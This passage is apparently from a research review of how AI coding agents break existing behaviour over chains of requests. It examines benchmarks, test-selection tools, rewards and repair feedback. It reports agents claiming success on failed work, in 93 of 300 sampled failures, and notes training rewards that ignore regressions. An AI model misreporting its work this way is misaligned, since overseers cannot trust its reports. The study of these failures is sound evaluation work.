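Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent would notice what the first one missed. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. A reviewer could make up to 60 model calls and write and run its own tests.

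| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% of pairs |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Stricter reviewers were not much better at telling wrong implementations from correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong implementations but also 58% of the correct ones.

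The results for pairs show this more clearly. GPT-6 Astra rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in 8.6% of pairs. The other two columns imply that it did the reverse in about 7%. It gave both versions the same verdict in most pairs, so its decision seems to have depended more on the request than on the code. Claude Opus 5.5 judged pairs correctly about five times as often as it got them backwards, but still accepted most of the wrong code.

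The GPT models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong implementations (68% to 82%) than of those by other models (37% to 52%). The reviews were blind, but a model may be more likely to accept an error that it would have made itself.

These mistakes were difficult to review because each wrong implementation had already been submitted as finished, so the set excluded any mistakes its author had noticed and fixed. The results therefore do not show how well these models review ordinary unfinished code, but they help explain why regressions survive. Mistakes that escape an agent's own checks also tend to escape another model's review.

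### Search tools and the harness

If agents break code mainly because they cannot find what depends on it, better search and editing tools should help. As part of their harness comparison on 58 chains, Cuadron and Gupta counted the chains with at least one regression:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands SDK | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 25 | 23 | 27 |
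| Kimi K3 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15 | 36 | 27 | 21 |

For the first three models, no harness changed the count by more than four chains, a difference chance could easily produce. GLM-5.3-Flash was the exception, with higher counts under the other harnesses. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the model itself because the other models did not react the same way, but they do not identify the mechanism.

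When a model failed a chain both with mini-SWE-agent and with another harness, it also often failed first at the same request (139 of 264 cases). This fits the earlier evidence that much of the risk lies in particular requests. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because the harnesses differ in several ways, and search tools are unlikely to help much in BOBA-bench's small projects.

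In *RepoClean*, Yuan and colleagues tested this more directly by giving three models a list of the files that contained obsolete code, without identifying the code itself. With the list, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 27.5% of the 40 tasks, up from 15%, so finding the right files had been part of its problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 17.5%, down from 20%, a difference of one task.

Qwen3.8-27B completed one more task with the list, but its average score for restoring failing test files fell from 58% to 45%. A run scores zero on this measure if it breaks any passing test file, so more regressions could explain the drop, but so could a failure to repair files. An agent can know which file to edit without knowing which parts of it the program still needs.

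### Rewards and practice tasks

Training could also teach agents to neglect existing behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each result, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Let T be 1 if a patch passes every target test and 0 otherwise, and let P be the same for protected tests. Two possible rewards are

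- r = T, which considers only the requested change;
- r = T × P, which follows SWE-bench's rule for a resolved issue.

The patch that fixes `parse_date` but breaks the invoice label earns a reward of 1 under r = T and 0 under r = T × P. Training with r = T therefore does not penalize breaking the label. The claim that training rewards do not account for regressions is true of recipes that use r = T, but not of those that use r = T × P.

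Published task collections can support either formula. *SWE-Hub* packages every task with a fixed environment and a standard command for running the tests, and allows a different definition of success for each type of task, such as passing a set of fail-to-pass tests or a hidden test suite. With the same environment and command, a trainer can reward only the fail-to-pass tests, which ignores regressions, or also include protected tests to penalize them.

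Even r = T × P does not penalise every regression. A patch that fails its target tests earns zero whether or not it also breaks something, so additional damage does not lower the reward. In BOBA-bench, regressions were more common when agents failed a request's own tests. This fits the incentive, but it is weak evidence because difficult requests could cause both kinds of failure.

The reward also depends on which protected tests the trainer runs. If the trainer runs only the test files that developers edited, as in SWE-bench, a regression in a distant part of the code may not lower the reward. And if every training task ends after one patch, the model never has to preserve a feature that it added in an earlier conversation. Most of the regressions in BOBA-bench occur in such features.

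Practice tasks could have a similar effect. The Qianfan Team argues that synthetic bugs are usually confined to one function or file and so give models little practice with faults that cross module boundaries. This is plausible, but to test it researchers would have to train the same model with and without such faults and compare how often each version breaks protected tests.

BOBA-bench results suggest that improving the model itself can greatly reduce regressions. With the same harness and requests, Claude Opus 5.5 caused regressions in just over half as many attempts as Claude Opus 4.8. The newer model may have been trained with a different reward or on better tasks, or it may simply be more capable in general. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

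## What an unnoticed regression does to later changes

A regression that nobody notices stays in the code, and later changes build on it. In the date example, the agent's change to `parse_date` left `due_label` crashing on invoices without a due date. Suppose the next task is to write a monthly report that lists every invoice with its label. If the agent calls `due_label` for each invoice, the report will crash too, even if the new code is correct. If the agent notices the crash, it may work around the bug inside the report, which leaves `due_label` broken and adds code that somebody will later have to remove.

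Agents' code could also hold back later work without failing any test. Programmers call a change technical debt when it meets an immediate need but makes future work harder, for instance by copying a block of code into five places instead of writing one function. Agents need to write better code if bad structure is the main problem, but if the main problem is failing tests, somebody needs to find and repair the failures before the next request. It is impossible to tell from a late failure in a chain of requests alone whether bad structure, an earlier failure or the difficulty of the request caused it.

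### The same request from two starting points

Pan and colleagues designed SWE-Maintain to separate the difficulty of a request from the state of the code. It contains 100 chains of three requests, which they checked by cumulative replay. They then ran every second and third request twice, with the same agent, instructions, limits and hidden tests. One run started from the developers' patches for the earlier requests, and the other from the agent's own patches. Each run was a new conversation, so the agent inherited only the code.

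If Y_D is 1 when the run from the developers' code succeeds and 0 when it fails, and Y_A is the same for the run from the agent's code, the cost of the agent's history is the average of

Y_A − Y_D

over all pairs. A hard request tends to lower both values, so its difficulty largely cancels out. A negative average means that agents do worse on their own code.

The researchers tested five systems, including mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across 1,996 pairs, agents completed about 46% of the later requests when they started from the developers' code and 40% when they started from their own, a loss of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The loss grew from 4.0 points at the second request to 7.2 at the third, when the code contained two earlier patches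 by the agent.

Both runs start the first request from identical code, so any difference in their results on it should reflect chance. The agent-history group did 1.8 points better on that request, so chance is unlikely to explain the later loss.

The loss is much larger if success also requires every earlier test in the chain to pass. By that standard, agents succeeded in 33.6% of runs that started from the developers' code and 19.6% of runs that started from their own, a difference of 14.0 percentage points.

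The runs that start from the developers' code also show new regressions directly. That code passes every earlier test, so the agent must have caused any failure of those tests at the end of the run. The gap between 46% and 34% means that in about 12% of these runs, the agent completed the new request but broke an earlier one. In BOBA-bench, the corresponding figure was about 2%. The models in SWE-Maintain may explain part of the difference, since neither is its maker's strongest. SWE-Maintain's instructions are also shorter, with a median of 24 words against 493, so the agents had less information about what the program should do.

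### Failing code and clean code

To find the source of the 14-point loss, Pan and colleagues split the pairs by whether the agent's code already failed an earlier test when the new request began. In the table, "full success" means that the code passes the new request's tests and all the earlier ones.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Full success from developers' code | Full success from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference on the new request alone |
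|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes every earlier test, next request not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the runs from such code ended with every test passing. As in BOBA-bench, inherited failures count against the new request even if the agent does all the new work correctly, so the last column is better evidence of harm to later work. On the new request alone, agents did 7.6 points worse when they started from their own failing code than from the developers' code.

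Most of these inherited failures probably came from requests the agent had never completed, rather than from regressions. The agents passed the hidden tests for about 43% of the first requests, so more than half of the second requests started from failing code. In 28% of these failing starting points, the agent had produced no valid patch for the preceding request. In another 26%, the tests failed because of a missing name or a function with different parameters, which could just mean that the agent chose a different design from the developers'.

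Such mismatches explain only part of the loss. In 38% of the failing starting points, the code ran but gave wrong results. Agents did 4.4 points worse on the new request when they started from this code than when they started from the developers' code (interval 1.0 to 7.7).

In one case, an agent repeated its own earlier mistake in a later change. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was working on unidiff, a Python library that reads lists of changes to files. It was first asked to add a function that accepts such a list as a single string. The agent split the string into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next request was to make the library's main class accept strings too. The agent found its own line-splitting code, reused it and failed again for the same reason. When it started from the developers' version of the code instead, it completed the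 second request.

Agents were no longer at a disadvantage when starting from their own code if that code passed every earlier test. Agents sometimes complete part of a later request early, which could inflate the success rate from their own code, so Pan and colleagues ran the next request's tests before the agent began. They removed 10 requests that already passed and 18 that they could not check. On the remaining 619, agents fully succeeded 2.7 percentage points more often from their own code than from the developers' code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

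For full success, the interval rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point, as Pan and colleagues conclude. But the interval for the new request alone runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so clean code written by agents could still make the next request somewhat harder to complete.

### Selection in the clean group

Easy chains are overrepresented among the clean starting points, because an agent is more likely to leave clean code behind when a chain is easy. Suppose that half of all chains are easy, with an 80% chance of success on each request, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that inherited failures do no harm. Of the clean starting points, 80% would come from easy chains, so the next request would succeed 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). From failing starting points, it would succeed 32% of the time. This 36-point gap would come entirely from the difference in difficulty,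 but it could be mistaken for damage done by inherited failures.

The data show this kind of selection. Even when agents started from the developers' code, they fully succeeded on 54.3% of the requests in the clean group and only 23.7% in the failing group. Pan and colleagues therefore compare the two histories on the same requests within each group, rather than comparing the groups with each other. They also report the results for all 1,996 pairs.

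This deals with the difference in difficulty, but it does not make the clean group representative, because agents may also write their best-structured code on the requests they get right. The result applies to agent code that passed the tests without help. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if somebody repaired the failing code on the harder requests.

The researchers also measured six structural properties of the agents' earlier changes that might explain why some clean code was a worse base than the developers', including size, complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on the changes. None predicted the 36 cases in which an agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that structure is harmless. For a patch with more added lines than usual, for example, the interval runs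 from half the normal odds of such a failure to nearly three times the normal odds.

A case from a library for reading schedules suggests that code structure can matter even when all the tests pass. The first request was to make the library work under Python 3. The developers defined module-wide replacements for two outdated names, while the agent changed only the lines that used them in one function. Both versions passed the tests for this request and the next. Later code from the project's history used the module-wide names, which the agent's version lacked, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third request failed. The design of the experiment contributed to this failure, because the developers had written the later code for their own version. Still, anyone working on several branches of a project could run into the same problem.

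### One failed request and the next

To examine the effect of a single failure more closely, Cuadron and Gupta let the agent continue to the next request after a silent miss, without telling it about the mistake. They excluded inherited failures by counting only failures of the next request's own tests.

For five models, the failure rate was 13 to 24 percentage points higher on requests that followed an undetected failure than on requests that followed a verified success. Requests that follow a failure may be harder in themselves, so the researchers also gave three of the models the same requests starting from the developers' code.

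| Model | Failure rate after a verified success | Same requests from developers' code | After an unrepaired failure | Difference between the last two rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points (12.4 to 27.2) |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, harder requests explain a substantial part of the increase. Even when they started from the developers' code, these models failed the requests about three times as often as requests that followed a verified success. The rest of the increase probably comes from the state of the code. For Kimi K3, the requests were no harder than usual, and the state of the code seems to explain the whole increase. The evidence is weakest for Claude Fable 5, whose interval includes zero.

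The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs from the developers' code started new conversations while the runs after a failure continued the old ones. An earlier test found that this made little difference. Two of the models also used different reasoning settings in the two conditions.

The harm extended to cases where the next request did not involve the code of the failed one. In those cases, the differences were 25.8 points for Claude Fable 5, 21.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 14.0 for Kimi K3. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 6 to 52 points. The harm may extend this far because some faults, such as a module that no longer loads, also affect code with no obvious connection to the original request.

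As in SWE-Maintain, these results do not separate regressions from requests that the agent never completed. A regression may do more harm than an unfinished request, because it damages code that other parts of the program already use, or less, because it may affect only a rare case. Determining which does more harm would require separate results for each kind of failure.

### How long failures last

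Agents seldom repair old failures by chance. In the first attempts on BOBA-bench, 12,401 tests failed at some point, nearly half of them because of regressions. Only 27% of these tests ever passed again. The share ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 5 to 33% for Claude Opus 5.5. The repairs typically came within one or two requests.

These shares give the most weight to failures that break many tests at once, so they are unreliable for comparing models. Claude Opus 5 had 1,112 failing tests and Claude Opus 5.5 had 437, although a similar number of chains had at least one failure (134 and 123). Among chains with at least one failure, the share that ended with every test passing was 22% for Claude Opus 5, 29% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% on average for all ten models.

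The low repair rates are unsurprising in a benchmark that hides the tests, because an agent repairs an old fault only if it comes across it while working on something else. Developers who keep earlier tests in the repository and run them would probably see more repairs. External feedback also helps, but it has a drawback, which the next section discusses.

Because most failures remain, later requests often start from code with several faults. In the continued runs, new requests failed their own tests 8% to 12% of the time, depending on the model, when no earlier fault was open. The rate was 13% to 22% with one open fault and 67% to 93% with five or more.

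Cuadron and Gupta call the increase in failures descriptive because they did not assign different numbers of faults to the same request. Each additional fault may make the next failure more likely, but requests with many open faults also come late in a chain and from runs that were already going badly. As in the invented example of easy and hard chains, faults would accumulate in hard chains even if none of them caused another. To measure the effect of each additional fault, researchers would have to give agents the same request in versions of the code with one, two or more faults.

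### Evidence against agent-written code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' code is a worse starting point for later changes even when it passes the existing tests. The researchers' method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. First, they delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, leaving only the names and parameters, and an agent writes the missing code. They keep its version only if it passes every protected test and still fails every target test, so that the original bug or missing feature remains. Second, an agent receives the original issue twice, once with the developers' code and once with the replacement.

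The experiment used four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) and 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. Some replacements did not meet the conditions, so Patel and colleagues compare the models on the 406 tasks that all four had in common.

In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents resolved fewer issues when they started from code written by agents than from code written by humans. The largest loss was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Several of the individual results mean little, because every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual is a single task, as is a 6-point difference on the feature benchmark FeatBench. Across all 406 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M2.5 each lost about 6 points and GLM 4.7 lost nearly 10, while GPT-5 resolved the same number from both starting points. The average loss was about 5.5 points.

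Common measures of poor code structure did not explain the loss. Patel and colleagues examined tasks in which only one of the two starting points led to success. They compared measures such as the number of statements and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function. Neither the complexity nor the length of the agent's replacement code helped predict which starting point would succeed.

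A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors. Among these tasks, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.8 times as high when the agent had made such a change (interval 1.15 to 2.9). Suppose the original date parser returns `None` for an empty string but raises an error for a string of spaces. An agent's rewrite might return `None` for both. If no test covers a string of spaces, the rewrite passes every protected test, but it no longer raises an error that a later fix might rely on.

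A language model labelled these changes, but the researchers checked 50 by hand and got similar results with a second model. A model also traced the causes of later failures and attributed only about a fifth of those examined to such a change. The cause of most of the others is unknown.

These cases make the distinction between structure and failing tests less clear. An altered error check changes behaviour in a way that no existing test detects, so it can be a regression in the broad sense. Part of the loss that Patel and colleagues attribute to poor maintainability may therefore come from unnoticed regressions.

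*SlopCodeBench*, which Orlanski, Roy and colleagues published in March 2026, examines how code grows more complex and verbose when agents repeatedly extend their own work. According to Cuadron and Gupta, it contains 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and no model solved more than 14.8% of the checkpoints by its strict measure or 28.1% by a looser one. Patel and colleagues point out that it measures agent code without comparing it with human code. Human projects also grow more complex as developers add features, so this growth alone doesn't show that agents' code is harder to maintain. Low success rates don't show this either, because the later checkpoints may be harder.

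### Where the findings conflict

The studies disagree about whether clean agent code is nearly as good a base for later changes as human code. Evidence that it is comes from SWE-Maintain and BOBA-bench. In BOBA-bench, Cuadron and Gupta compared the two kinds of code for eleven models. Depending on the model, success on the next request was between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher on agent code than on human code, with an average loss of about one point. The interval for the difference excluded zero for three models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2). The average loss in CodeThread was clearly larger, at 5.5 points.

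Overlap between the two changes could explain part of this. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites the same functions that the next issue involves, so even a small change in behaviour is likely to matter, but in SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later requests are independent of the earlier ones. The models in CodeThread are also older, and newer models may preserve untested behaviour better.

Patel and colleagues discard agent code that already fixes the next issue, which could make agent code look worse by removing some cases where the agent wrote better code than the developers. Cuadron and Gupta's selection could instead make agent code look better, because they leave out projects in which a model never built a fully passing starting point. Depending on the model, this excludes between 40 and 64 of their 140 projects.

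A model trained on a popular project may also fix the developers' version more easily than an unfamiliar replacement. Pan and colleagues considered this possibility for SWE-Maintain but found no such advantage in the clean group, where it should also have appeared. The effect could be stronger in CodeThread, which includes SWE-bench Verified, because that benchmark's projects are among the best known in Python.

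The results on growing complexity conflict less with the others than they seem to, because code can become longer and more tangled for some time before it makes agents fail. Cuadron and Gupta tested this in a limited way with BOBA-bench, comparing agent and human code after 4, 9 and 14 completed requests. The disadvantage of agent code did not grow consistently, but the intervals after 14 requests are wide and most of the projects are small. Poor structure could still matter in a large project after hundreds of changes.

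All these experiments also use an agent as the next developer. Patel and colleagues did not test people on agent-written code because that would have required recruiting many developers. An agent can read a long function in seconds, but a person who has to review or repair it may struggle much more with its length and complexity.

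## Ways to prevent regressions and what they cost

An agent that finds a regression before submitting can repair it before any later request depends on the damaged code. The simplest way to find one is to run the project's existing tests. In the date example, the repository contained a test for invoices without a due date. If the agent had run that test after editing `parse_date`, the failure would have led it to `due_label`, and the agent could have changed both files.

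### Running the whole test suite

Running the full test suite gives the most protection that existing tests can offer, but in a large project it may take too long to repeat after every edit. The output can also be too long for a language model, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* that large suites exceed this limit, distract the model with irrelevant results and make each repair more expensive.

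A full run also includes more flaky tests, and when one fails, the agent has to work out whether its patch caused the failure. It can rerun the failing tests on the original code, but that takes more time, and a flaky test may happen to pass there.

The BOBA-bench results showed that a passing local run is weak evidence that the code is correct, and the same is true of a passing run of the full suite. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 failed requests and found 93 in which the agent claimed success after the project's own suite had passed.

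### Running only the affected tests

Regression test selection avoids running the full test suite, but it needs a record of what each test depends on. Alonso and colleagues describe several ways to build one. One tool records which files each test opens, then reruns the tests that opened a changed file. The invoice test loads `invoices.py`, which loads `dates.py`, so the tool would rerun it after an edit to `dates.py`. It would also rerun tests that load `dates.py` for some unrelated function.

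Other tools work with smaller units. Some read the source code and record dependencies between classes. Chianti, a tool for Java, compares which methods call which in the old and new versions of a program. With a more detailed record, a tool can usually select fewer tests, but the record takes more work to build. If a dependency is missing from the record, a regression can go undetected.

Developers usually run these tools on a server after someone submits a change. An agent can use the same information earlier, while it can still correct its patch.

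### Filtering candidate patches

Some repair systems write several patches for one issue and use tests to choose among them. If three patches all make `parse_date` raise an error but one also breaks the invoice label, the system discards the one that fails the invoice test. Agentless, a system from 2024, used existing regression tests this way, but according to Chen and colleagues, its developers found that ranking patches by these tests was not accurate enough to put the correct patch first. Existing tests cannot distinguish between patches that all pass them, and they seldom cover the reported bug.

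TestPrune, the tool that Chen and colleagues built, tries to give such systems a small set of relevant tests. It has to choose them before a patch exists, so it starts by guessing which code the patch will change:

1. A language model reads the issue and names the files, then the functions, that are probably at fault.
2. The model picks the test files most likely to exercise those functions. TestPrune runs the passing tests in them and records which lines of the suspicious functions each test executes.
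3. TestPrune selects the test that covers the most lines, removes those lines from the list and repeats until no remaining test adds anything. If up to three tests tie, it keeps them all, and if more tie, the model chooses among them.

A variant of the third step ranks the tests by their total coverage and does not remove lines that earlier choices have covered.

The resulting set is on average more than 1,000 times smaller than the full suite and covers 71% as many of the faulty lines. With these tests, Agentless resolved 9.4% to 12.9% more issues on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. These gains are relative, so a system that had resolved 40% of its issues would now resolve about 44% or 45%. SWE-agent and Trae Agent, which work in an open-ended loop, resolved 8.0% to 9.4% more issues, also in relative terms, while their average cost per issue fell by 8% to 23%. Selecting the tests cost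 $0.02 per issue with GPT-4o and $0.05 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The gains are measured in resolved issues, so it is unclear how much came from avoiding regressions and how much from fixing more bugs. TestPrune's selection method can also miss remote regressions. Dozens of tests may reach the same lines of a widely used function through different callers, and TestPrune treats most of them as redundant. In the date example, it could keep a test that calls `parse_date` directly and drop the invoice test because both execute the same lines of that function, even though only the invoice test checks what `due_label` does with the result.

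### A map from code to tests

TDAD, which Alonso and colleagues presented in March 2026, keeps such indirect links. It is a form of test impact analysis, which identifies the tests an edit could affect.

TDAD first reads every Python file in the repository and builds a graph whose nodes are files, functions, classes and tests. An edge means that a file contains a function, one function calls another, one file imports another, one class inherits from another or a test exercises a piece of code. TDAD links tests to code mainly by name, so it links `test_dates.py` to `dates.py`. If a name fits several source files, it prefers the nearest one in the directory tree.

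Given a changed file, TDAD then looks for tests in four ways and scores each one:

score = 0.7 × weight of the link type + 0.3 × confidence in the link.

| How the test is linked to the change | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests the changed code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Its file depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| It reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
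| It imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

Suppose TDAD finds the invoice test only through the call from `due_label` to `parse_date`. The test's score is then 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.658. Scores of 0.8 or more count as high priority and scores below 0.5 as low, so the invoice test has medium priority. If TDAD finds a test in several ways, it keeps the highest score. By default, it selects up to 50 tests.

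Alonso and colleagues set these weights by judgement. They report that they later refined them in an automated loop, in which Claude Code proposed one change to TDAD at a time and the loop kept or rejected it based on how many of ten benchmark issues the agent resolved. Because changes were selected only by issues resolved, and no regression occurred in any round, the loop could not have tuned the weights to prevent regressions.

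The agent receives a text file instead of the graph. Each line of the file pairs a source file with a test file. The agent also gets about 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the text file for the source files it changed, run the tests listed there and repair any failures. The search takes one ordinary command, so the text file takes almost no effort to use once TDAD has built it.

A map built by reading code can still miss dependencies. Alonso and colleagues note that it cannot follow code that chooses or creates functions while the program runs. It could also miss a function that only reads data the changed code writes, such as Django's session decoder, or a fault that appears only under one country's settings.

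### The experiment with 100 issues

Alonso and colleagues tested the map on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model that they compressed to run on consumer hardware. They compared an agent given an ordinary prompt, one also given instructions for test-driven development (writing a test before the code that should pass it), and one given both the test-first approach and the map.

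| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Protected tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |

The paper concludes that the map reduced regressions by 70%, while test-first instructions without the map made them worse. It explains that the long instructions took up space the small model needed for code and encouraged it to attempt larger changes without knowing which tests were at risk.

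The last row supports neither conclusion. The agent broke something on 26 issues with the ordinary prompt and on 25 in each of the other conditions. (The paper gives the last percentage as 33.3%, but 25 of 74 is 33.8%.) Alonso and colleagues regard the test-level rate as more informative because it reflects severity. As the earlier discussion of the two rates showed, though, a few large patches can dominate it. Their own list of five severe cases makes it possible to check for this:

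| Issue and number of protected tests | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 (322) | 322 broken | 4 broken | 12 broken |
| astropy-8872 (80) | 80 broken | 80 broken | no patch |
| django-13089 (352) | 4 broken | 352 broken | no patch |
| django-11532 (148) | no patch | 148 broken | no patch |
| django-11299 (103) | no patch | 103 broken | no patch |
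| All other issues | 156 of 8,491 (1.8%) | 112 of 7,035 (1.6%) | 143 of 8,214 (1.7%) |

Outside these five issues, the three conditions have almost the same rate. The agent with the map broke 407 fewer tests than the agent with the ordinary prompt. One Astropy issue accounts for 310 of the 407, two issues on which the agent with the map submitted nothing account for 84, and the remaining issues account for 13. On the Astropy issue, the agent with test-first instructions and no map broke even fewer tests, 4, so the map was not needed to avoid that failure.

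Test-first instructions appear harmful for the same reason. Three Django issues added 599 broken tests, and on two of them the agent with the ordinary prompt submitted no patch that could break anything. On the issues outside the table, the agent with test-first instructions broke the fewest tests.

The five issues should still count, because a tool that prevented a few disasters would be worth having even if it did nothing about smaller regressions. But the experiment ran each condition once, and one Astropy patch accounts for most of the result. A slightly different prompt can lead a model to a different patch for reasons unrelated to the map. To find out whether the map prevents disasters, researchers would need to run each condition several times and compare the results on issues where the agent submitted a patch under both conditions.

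Another drawback is that the agent submitted empty patches for 26 issues with the map, compared with 14 with the ordinary prompt. Alonso and colleagues believe it held back when the map indicated a risk. However, it also submitted empty patches for 25 issues with test-first instructions and no map, so the instructions probably explain most of the increase.

The researchers also report that no patch in any condition both resolved its issue and caused a regression, and infer that suppressing harmful patches loses few correct repairs. This result may simply follow from how "resolved" was measured. The paper defines it by target tests alone, but the experiment used SWE-bench's grading software, which also requires the protected tests to pass. If the researchers took their counts from that software's verdict, no patch that caused a regression could have counted as resolved.

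It appears that they did. The three conditions produced 91 resolved patches in total, and about a third of all patches caused regressions. If the two outcomes were unrelated, roughly 30 resolved patches would have regressions. Patches that fix the bug are probably safer than average, but it is still surprising that *TDAD* reports none with regressions. In BOBA-bench, most regressions occurred in requests whose own tests all passed. The zero overlap in *TDAD* is therefore poor evidence that repairs and regressions rarely occur together.

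A second experiment used 25 issues with a different model and harness. The agent submitted 17 patches with TDAD and ten without it, and resolved eight and six issues respectively. It caused no regressions in either condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether TDAD prevents them.

Running the affected tests before submission still makes sense, because agents can easily avoid a regression that a visible test detects. But Alonso and colleagues have not shown that their map makes agents much better at it.

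### Telling the agent that its work failed

When an agent cannot run the tests that would reveal a fault, someone else may notice it after submission. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much it helps to tell the agent only that a fault exists. They ran the ten models through all 280 chains of BOBA-bench again. If any test for the current or earlier requests in a chain failed, the agent got one chance to repair the code before the next request. It started a new conversation that contained the specification and a message that external verification had failed.

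The table compares these runs with the first attempts without feedback, using the same definitions of completion and regression rate as before.

| Model | Chains completed, no feedback | Chains completed, with feedback | Regression rate, no feedback | Regression rate, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
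| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

Across the ten models, completion rose by 1 to 22 percentage points and the regression rate rose by 3 to 9. The interval for the increase in regressions excludes zero for only four models, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all ten.

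Cuadron and Gupta attribute the extra regressions to the new conversation, because the agent has to work out again how the code works before it can fix it. Two other causes probably contribute. Each repair round adds edits that could break something. And a test can regress only after it has passed, so each test the agent repairs is one more that can break later.

For most users, completing more chains is still worth the extra breakages, because completion is measured on the final code and already accounts for any damage left there. GLM-5.3 completed many more chains with a small increase in breakages along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost no additional chains and broke something in more of its chains. The repair rounds also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, depending on the model.

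Feedback seems to work better when the agent still has the conversation in which it made the mistake. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked through each chain in one conversation, the same message and repair round raised its completion from 44% to 59%. This gain is not directly comparable with the one in the table, because every request in those runs had to pass in turn, after a repair if necessary, but the difference between the two gains is large.

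Repairing a mistake also made the next request less likely to fail. In the single-conversation runs, GPT-6 Astra failed 5% of requests that followed a repaired mistake, close to its rate after a verified success, compared with 28% after an unrepaired mistake. Part of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the chain, because the mistakes that an agent repairs may be the easier ones.

### Naming the failing test

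A specific report helps much more than a bare one. Cuadron and Gupta restored the code at each point where a repair was due and gave two models either the bare message or the same message with the names of the failing tests, in a new conversation each time.

| Model | Message | Failures repaired in one round | Rounds that broke a protected test | Breaking rounds per 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
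| Claude Opus 5.5 | Bare | 16.8% | 7.2% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | With test names | 44.5% | 12.0% | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Bare | 12.6% | 4.9% | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | With test names | 37.1% | 12.6% | 34 |

With the test names, a single round was more likely to break something, which Cuadron and Gupta attribute to the agents' larger changes. But the agents also repaired far more, so there were fewer breakages per successful repair (last column).

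After four rounds of the bare message, Claude Opus 5.5 had repaired 28.8% of the failures and GPT-6.1 Sol 14.4%, both less than after one round with the test names. Repetition worked better in single conversations, where GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 30% of its failures after one bare message and 48% after four, close to the 46% it repaired in one round with the test names. Four more rounds raised the total only to 54%.

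In these experiments, the reports came from the hidden tests and were always correct. A team without such tests needs another way to get this information, such as trying the requested feature or writing its own tests. The earlier review experiment showed that a second model is not reliable enough to provide it.

### False alarms

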